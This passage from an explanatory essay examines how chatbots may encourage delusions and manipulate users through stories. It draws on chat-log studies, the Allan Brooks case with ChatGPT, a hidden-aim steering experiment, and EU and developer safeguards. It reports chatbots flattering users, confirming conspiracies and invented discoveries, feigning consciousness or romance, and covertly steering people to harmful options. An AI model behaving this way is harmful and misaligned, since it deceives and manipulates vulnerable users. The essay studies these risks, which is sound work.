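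They also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They searched for these signs in both moderate and severe cases, so the two percentages don't mean that most severe conversations did harm. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in things such as coordinated surveillance. Some had apparently ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs. Most of the users still held them when the conversation ended.

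Claude most often endorsed what the user had already said, or gave precise answers to questions that had no precise answer. It seldom invented the story itself. The most common subject was what somebody else thought or felt, such as whether an ex-partner was a narcissist. These are the questions for which people most need stories about others and are least able to check them. In the worst conversations, users went from a vague suspicion to believing in an organised conspiracy, and treated each reply of "CONFIRMED" as further proof.

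Such rare events are hard to count. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can confuse a moderate case with a severe one. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 severe ratings would be mistakes. It also couldn't check whether users' claims were true, and some people who say that someone is following them are right. On the other hand, the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who realise later that they were misled may never tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figure for adopted beliefs as a likely minimum.

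The study adds evidence from real users to the experiments on training for approval. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who left feedback may have changed. The study did not compare AI with human friends, who also take sides when someone complains about an ex.

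### Chat logs from people who report harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Many of them came from a support group. Gemini, a language model, labelled each message for 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, though nearly as well as the readers agreed with each other.

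In the published version, Moore and colleagues found flattery or excessive agreement in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots often rephrased and extended what the user had said, and added that the user was unique or that the idea had enormous implications. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same in its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious.

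One user asked for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the text had produced "emergent behavior", treating a story it had written on request in an earlier conversation as evidence.

The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how common delusions are among users. It also can't show that flattery caused them, since chatbots may flatter people who stay well just as often. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or lonely people may both talk for longer and look for romance.

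In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations and had them write the next reply. Every model produced fewer delusional or flattering replies than the original chatbots had, but none avoided them entirely. Some of the improvement comes from the researchers choosing excerpts for how badly the original conversation had gone. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, also did much better when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when the prompt included more of the earlier conversation, so a test with a single question could miss the problem.

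### Three weeks with ChatGPT

The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT, and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that endangered the internet. He gave the whole transcript to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times*. It contained about 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT.

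| Stage | What Brooks added | What ChatGPT added |
|---|---|---|
| First afternoon | A question about pi, and a remark that science takes a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world | Praise for the remark as highly insightful |
| The idea grows | A vague theory about numbers and time, and doubts because he hadn't finished high school | A name for the theory, and assurances that he wasn't crazy |
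| The danger | A request for proof | A claim that it had used the theory to break standard encryption, and advice to warn the authorities |
| The silence | Letters to security experts and government agencies, and worry when few replied | The explanation that his discovery was too serious for them to answer, and that someone was probably watching him |
| The end | A question to another chatbot, Google's Gemini | An admission, when he confronted it, that the story wasn't real |

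Brooks provided the starting point and put in the effort, but most of the plot came from ChatGPT, including a discovery, a threat and a reason why nobody believed him. Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, suggested to the newspaper that chatbots might have learned this kind of urgency from thrillers and film scripts. ChatGPT's explanation for the experts' silence also made the story hard to disprove, because either a reply or silence could be taken as confirmation.

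He asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Gemini, which hadn't seen the earlier conversation, told him the chance that it was true was close to zero. But when the journalists gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both went along with it much as ChatGPT had. Like GPT-5.4 in the later tests, they did worse when given more of the story.

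Professionals disagreed about whether Brooks had been ill, even though a complete record existed. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in response to conflicting evidence, and Brooks gave up his belief when he received such evidence. He had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read parts of the transcript for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode and noted that he had been sleeping and eating too little and using cannabis. But the therapist he saw that summer didn't think he had been psychotic.

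### Why chatbots might encourage delusions

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted such cases in 2023, before any were widely reported. He suggested that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction might feed delusions in people already prone to psychosis. Users also can't see how a chatbot works, which leaves plenty of room for speculation. After cases were reported, he gave more weight to chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

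In 2025, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed news reports of delusions among chatbot users. These users often began with practical tasks, moved on to personal or philosophical questions and gradually became preoccupied with one idea. They typically believed that they had a spiritual mission, that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. Few seemed to have the hallucinations or disordered thinking that usually accompany psychosis. Morrin and colleagues proposed that chatbots mirror and amplify delusions in vulnerable people, but left open whether chatbots can cause psychosis in anyone else. Journalists are more likely to report dramatic cases, so the pattern may not be typical.

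The philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a delusion can belong to both the user and the chatbot. The chatbot stores and develops the story, as a diary might, but it also responds like a companion who believes it. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot companion responded admiringly when he told it he was an assassin. On Christmas Day 2021, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Osler's account fits what is known about self-narration, since people's stories about themselves depend partly on others accepting them. But it is better at explaining how such a delusion persists than why so few users develop one.

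A simulation shows that a chatbot's agreement alone could in principle lead users to false beliefs. The Decoder describes research in which simulated users each talked for 100 rounds to a chatbot that sometimes chose whichever reply best supported the user's opinion, whether or not it was true. When the chatbot always did this, half of the simulated users became more than 99% confident of something false. When it did so only 10% of the time, these errors were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The results may not carry over directly to real users, who also have friends and other sources of information, and who stop to sleep.

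Sleep loss is one of several other explanations. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who had been taking a prescribed stimulant and had barely slept for a day and a half. She asked ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It told her that a full copy of his mind was impossible but that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and later told her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. The delusion returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulant, lost sleep on a trip and gone back to using chatbots heavily.

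Any or all of these could have caused the relapse. The illness may also come before the heavy chatbot use. People in the early stages of mania sleep less, talk more and have grand ideas, and they can talk to a chatbot at four in the morning, when friends are unavailable. Heavy use would then be a symptom, even if the chatbot's replies made things worse. People have also long had delusions about new technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine was controlling them through invisible wires. Some people who now have delusions about chatbots might otherwise have had them about something else.

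Coincidence alone would produce a great many cases. A 2019 analysis of studies from many countries estimated that about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If these users are typical of the population, then about

800,000,000 × 27 / 100,000 = 216,000

of them would become psychotic every year even if chatbots were harmless. Many would have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That figure counts people who were unwell while using ChatGPT, whatever had made them so.

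A search of the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark found 38 whose use of a chatbot may have harmed them, most often by reinforcing their delusions. The true number could be higher, because many patients wouldn't mention a chatbot and many doctors wouldn't ask. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient talked to a chatbot about his delusions doesn't show that he would have been better off without it.

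Doctors could start by asking every patient with a first episode of psychosis about chatbot use in the preceding months, and asking similar people without psychosis the same questions. If, after allowing for sleep and drug use, the patients had used chatbots much more even before their first symptoms, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation. Chat logs would help establish the order of events, because patients may not remember whether the idea or the long nights came first.

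## Whether persuasive AI stories manipulate, and whether the risk is distinctive

ChatGPT spent three weeks encouraging Allan Brooks to believe in an imaginary discovery, though nobody at OpenAI wanted him to believe in it. Many people would call this manipulation, but whether it was depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about the definition.

Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Stories don't fit neatly into either category. Ana's story gives parents no argument to inspect, yet few people would call every story about measles manipulative.

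### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), mentions reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. The teenagers could see the advertisement but couldn't tell why it had appeared at that moment. The main objection to this account is that some manipulation is obvious to its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure.

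Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would be a clear case, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Taken strictly, this definition excludes most of what we call manipulation. A politician who quotes the Bible only to seem like his religious audience is manipulating them, but he relies on their ability to draw conclusions from what he says. If any influence other than argument counts as bypassing reason, the definition includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

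In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if someone dwells on a detail that hardly matters to the decision. Philosophers disagree about whose standards count. If a campaigner sincerely believes that vaccines are deadly and terrifies parents about them, he is manipulating the parents by objective standards but not by his own. Nagging is also hard to count as manipulation on Noggle's account, because it needn't involve a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 he extended the account to cover pressure that makes people act against their own better judgement.

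### Applying the accounts to four stories

Imagine four cases. A novel is about a man who drives home drunk and kills a child. A clinic's leaflet tells Ana's story, which is true. A chatbot supports its view of immigration policy by describing its years as a nurse at the border. Maya talks to a chatbot every evening, and it retells her week as the latest episode in a struggling student's comeback, always stopping at a point that makes her want to return the next day.

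| Story | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass reason? | Does it aim at faulty beliefs or feelings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel about drink-driving | Mostly not, because readers can see the moral | Only on the loose reading | Not if the fear suits the danger |
| True patient story in a leaflet | Not if the clinic puts its name on it | Only on the loose reading | Only if the clinic presents a rare outcome as typical |
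| Chatbot's invented past | Yes, if the user believes it | Not on the strict reading | Yes |
| Retelling Maya's life to keep her talking | Yes, if she doesn't know why it stops where it does | Partly, if habit brings her back | Possibly, but perhaps nobody is aiming at anything |

The novel is the least worrying case. Its readers chose to have a writer play on their feelings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on an audience's feelings in drama may not be wrong. But readers are less likely to notice that they are picking up incidental facts, so a novelist who deliberately planted false ones would be influencing them covertly.

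The leaflet shows how a true story could be manipulative. If the staff searched a thousand cases for the most frightening one and hoped that parents would think it typical, they would be trying to cause fear out of proportion to the danger. Under Noggle's account, that is manipulation even if every word is accurate. Printing the outbreak figures below the story would be good evidence that the staff weren't trying to cause undue fear.

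The invented nurse seems the clearest case of manipulation, yet it doesn't fit the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. A nurse who had worked at the border would probably know something about immigration, so a user who gives the story extra weight is reasoning sensibly from false evidence. If the user had asked the chatbot to play a nurse, the story itself wouldn't be manipulation under any of the three accounts.

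Maya's case is harder because everything the chatbot tells her may be true. She knows that it is retelling her week, but not that it stops where it does because such endings bring people back, and that is enough to count as hidden influence. The story may also keep her attention on the drama of her week when she should be thinking about her revision. But Noggle's account requires that someone is trying to do this, and the company may have only rewarded the model for replies that users liked.

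### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Much the same could happen when a company selects stories for their appeal. The model kept producing cliffhangers about Maya's life because users came back, though nobody had asked for them.

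People can manipulate each other without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it is enough for manipulation. But Joan presumably has some resentment that she hasn't admitted to herself, whereas a selection procedure has no feelings. Some philosophers therefore say that software can manipulate only in a looser sense.

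Michael Klenk defines manipulation by indifference instead of an intention to trick. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he accepts that trickery explains many clear cases but argues that it fails to explain the most important ones. On his view, a manipulator uses whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this idea to systems that choose content because it holds people's attention. The idea also fits training for appeal well, since the reward depends on the user's response, not on whether the story helped her see anything clearly.

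However, the indifference view may be too broad. A thriller writer who only wants to keep people turning pages is just as indifferent to their reasons. The two cases may differ in what the audience wants, since thriller readers want suspense and Maya wants to understand what happened to her this week.

Another approach is to look for the intention in the people who built the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that we can infer a system's intention from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, gives the example of a rehabilitation robot designed to maximise engagement, which might avoid exercises that patients find difficult but need. A careful designer could predict that this would slow patients' recovery, even though no designer intends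 it.

So on some accounts of manipulation, a model selected only for appeal can manipulate people without anyone having planned it. This affects who is to blame. A company might honestly say at first that it didn't know its stories were keeping lonely users awake, but once its own tests show this, it is choosing to keep rewarding those stories.

### An experiment with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot has a harmful aim. They asked 233 people to imagine either shopping for a product such as a fitness tracker or dealing with a personal problem such as a quarrel with a close friend. In each of three scenarios, people rated four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One option suited the needs of the person in the scenario, while the other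 three were harmful, such as a product with a hidden subscription or a plan to avoid the friend.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the chatbot. The neutral version was instructed to help the user. The second secretly aimed to steer the user to a particular harmful option. It earned 100 points for doing so, 50 for steering them to any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

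| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problem: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problem: moved towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Adding the list of tactics made no measurable difference to these choices, so the hidden aim alone was enough to influence them. At least three quarters of the people in every group called their chatbot helpful. In the shopping scenarios, 13% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had only the hidden aim, and 29% did when it also had the tactics. Fewer than 10% noticed anything in the conversations about personal problems. The chatbots hid their aim and steered people towards options the chatbots had been told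 were worse, so this was manipulation on both Noggle's account and Susser and colleagues'.

The percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary life. The products had no brand names and nobody spent any money, so people had little reason to resist. Part of the gap comes from the neutral chatbot, which helped people choose well. The tests used for the table treated each person's three choices as if they came from three different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

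The experiment also didn't test stories. The chatbot's most common tactic was to associate the target with pleasant feelings, for instance by asking users to imagine how happy they would be with it. That is a little like telling a story about someone's future, but Sabour and colleagues didn't test it separately. They also wrote the harmful aim into the prompt, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do with such an aim but doesn't show whether rewarding appeal would give it one.

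### How easy people are to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than such experiments suggest. He argues that if listeners had believed everything, liars would have exploited them until they were better off not listening. For communication to survive, listeners had to benefit from it on average, so people evolved what he calls open vigilance, the ability to judge a claim by its plausibility, the arguments for it and how reliable its source is. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that people who believe false things about vaccines have usually heard the truth as well. He thinks rejecting good information is a bigger mistake than accepting the false claims.

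Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) apply this view to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that better writing tools help reliable sources too. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation, they argue, that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance.

The usual reply is that vigilance evolved for conversations with other people. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that the qualities that make chatbots useful may also help them bypass this vigilance. This is a hypothesis, but it has some support from the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-4o promoted false theories about as well as it refuted them. If people were good at telling truth from falsehood in such conversations, the truth should have had a clearer advantage.

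Mercier could answer that those participants became hardly more willing to post the theories, and that vigilance matters most when people act. He observes that an employee who sees her boss shredding documents is often afraid to speak, while people who accuse the CIA of mass murder do so in public. The accusers may not believe their claim in the way the employee believes what she saw.

His account of what does change minds is a bigger problem for his argument. In the interview, he described long conversations with someone people have no reason to distrust, who can answer objections and share experiences. He found it hard to imagine how anyone could provide such conversations on a large scale, but chatbots now offer many of their features. *Misinformation reloaded?* set aside the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with users and then mislead them, because it was speculative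 in 2023. Since then, chat logs have shown users falling in love with chatbots that confirmed their delusions. Those users were few and unusual, but they had a relationship with the chatbot that people don't have with a stranger whose propaganda they read.

### Five proposed differences from human storytelling

Cost is the most obvious difference. A model can write a separate story for every patient at a clinic for less than a human writer would charge for one. Mercier replies that attention is the scarce resource, since someone might pay a few thousand dollars for an opinion piece and then a lot more to get people on Facebook to read it. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The influence operations that failed to find an audience are evidence for this. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that people open every day, because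 its owner already has their attention. A large company's model can also spread the same bad habit to millions of users at once. Globo's soap operas reached millions too, but their viewers all saw the same episodes and could argue about them.

A story tailored to one person might also persuade better. Mercier expects any real gain in persuasion from AI to come from this tailoring. He says that a book by the philosopher Peter Singer can't answer each reader's objections, but Singer probably could in person. So far, personalisation has done little to make political chatbots more persuasive. A 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, however, found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive. Findings may differ partly because researchers personalise messages in different ways. Mercier also argues that a story made for one person is unlikely to spread, because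 people like to discuss what they read and watch, and such a story gives them less to share. That would limit the reach of a false story, but fewer people would see it and notice that it was false.

The user of a chatbot can help write the story. Maya supplies the characters and the doubts, and the chatbot turns them into a plot. The experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that people may adopt views they helped put into words. But a co-author can also refuse, as people using the As-If Machine usually did. People also invent stories with each other, and Dennett thought that therapists and patients had together invented many cases of multiple personality. But a therapist sees Maya for an hour a week, while a chatbot can work on the same story with her for hours every day, as ChatGPT did with Brooks. Researchers have not run experiments on anything close to that.

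Developers can also select stories by measuring how people respond. This could matter a great deal, because O'Keefe and Hoeken found that nobody can reliably predict whether a particular story will persuade better than another message. A company with millions of users can simply try both, keep the more persuasive one and repeat, without understanding why it worked. But storytellers have long done a slower version of this. Dickens sent the hero of *Martin Chuzzlewit* to America when the serial sold poorly, and advertisers test several versions of a campaign. The measured gains from picking a political chatbot's most persuasive replies have also been modest. Selecting for each user separately seems newer. In the simulated experiments on approval, models learned to manipulate only the few users who rewarded it, which a novelist writing for everyone couldn't do.

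Finally, a chatbot has no experiences to report and no personal reputation to lose. Voters have some reason to believe a canvasser's story, because she could be embarrassed if she were caught lying. A chatbot can claim to be a trauma counsellor to one person and a nurse to the next. People therefore lose one of the clues that open vigilance relies on. The best objection is that people know this about chatbots, and agree less with stories they think AI wrote. The company behind a chatbot also has a reputation to lose, as OpenAI found when journalists published Brooks's transcript. So this difference matters most when people mistake the chatbot for a human or can't trace it to a company, as on Reddit.

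### The case that none of this is new

All five features have some human precedent, so a sceptic could conclude that AI stories pose the same risk as novels, advertising and propaganda. People have often exaggerated that risk. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that made him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Michael Phillips reviewed the evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

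Precedent isn't entirely reassuring, because human propaganda can do terrible harm without personalisation or a reward model, as the radio station that broadcast against Rwanda's Tutsi did. The sceptic's argument is also weaker against AI's persuasive features combined than against each one alone. A con artist can fit his story to one victim, and a broadcaster can reach millions, but neither can tailor stories to millions of people in private for months.

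No published experiment has tested that combination. A test would need to give people the same story, add one feature at a time, such as their own details or the chance to reply, and compare the chatbot with a human in the same role. Even if the combination proved powerful, most of it would also apply to arguments. The best candidate for a risk specific to stories is the retelling of a user's own life, because Maya can't look up what her failed exam meant.

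### Safeguards and stories with nothing to check

Suppose Maya asks her chatbot for a bedtime story, and it tells her about a girl who leaves university and is happy working by the sea. The model has learned to tell such stories because students who doubt their choices talk to it for longer. The story is fiction, so it contains no false claim about the world. Instructing the model to be accurate, which worked fairly well against conspiracy theories, would give it nothing to correct.

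Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended the harm, so it might not be able to defend itself by arguing that nobody planned the stories.

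A regulator would still struggle to apply the ban to Maya. It would have to show that the story impaired her judgement and led her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. She might have left university anyway, and one story usually has too small an effect to detect in one person. If she stayed but came to think of herself as someone who gives up, the ban wouldn't apply, because it concerns behaviour.

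The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers beliefs. Signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A million students who each heard a slightly different story might count as a large population, but only if someone noticed the pattern. The code would probably not cover a small model selected for appeal, although selection can make such a model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

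Developers also set their own thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added one to its safety framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks that April, choosing to address it through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. A threshold for severe harm is unlikely to catch many small changes in how people see themselves.

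*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests for such manipulation. The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, and instructed it either to use manipulative methods or not to deceive. Afterwards, they measured people's beliefs and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

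The researchers also had another model search the policy conversations for eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model talking to people was instructed to manipulate them and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's policy views or willingness to act. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure.

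Storytelling isn't one of the eight signs, and the story about the girl by the sea contains none of them, so a test that only counted signs would not flag it. Measuring beliefs and behaviour is more promising, because it could detect an influence whatever form it took. But these conversations could be as short as five exchanges, and the researchers measured the results in the same session, so they would miss the influence of a story that developed over several months.

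Labels would help Maya least, because she already knows she is talking to a machine. The AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, require a chatbot's provider to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Publishers must also label AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This second rule doesn't normally cover novels or bedtime stories. A more useful notice would tell Maya that the company rewards replies that keep people talking. But biased writing assistants still influenced people who had been warned about the bias.

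The company is best placed to find out whether its stories do harm. It could randomly give some consenting users a model not rewarded for long conversations, then ask all the participants several months later about their sleep, friendships and plans. If more of the students using the ordinary model had left their courses, the company would have evidence of harm without having to find a false sentence in any story.
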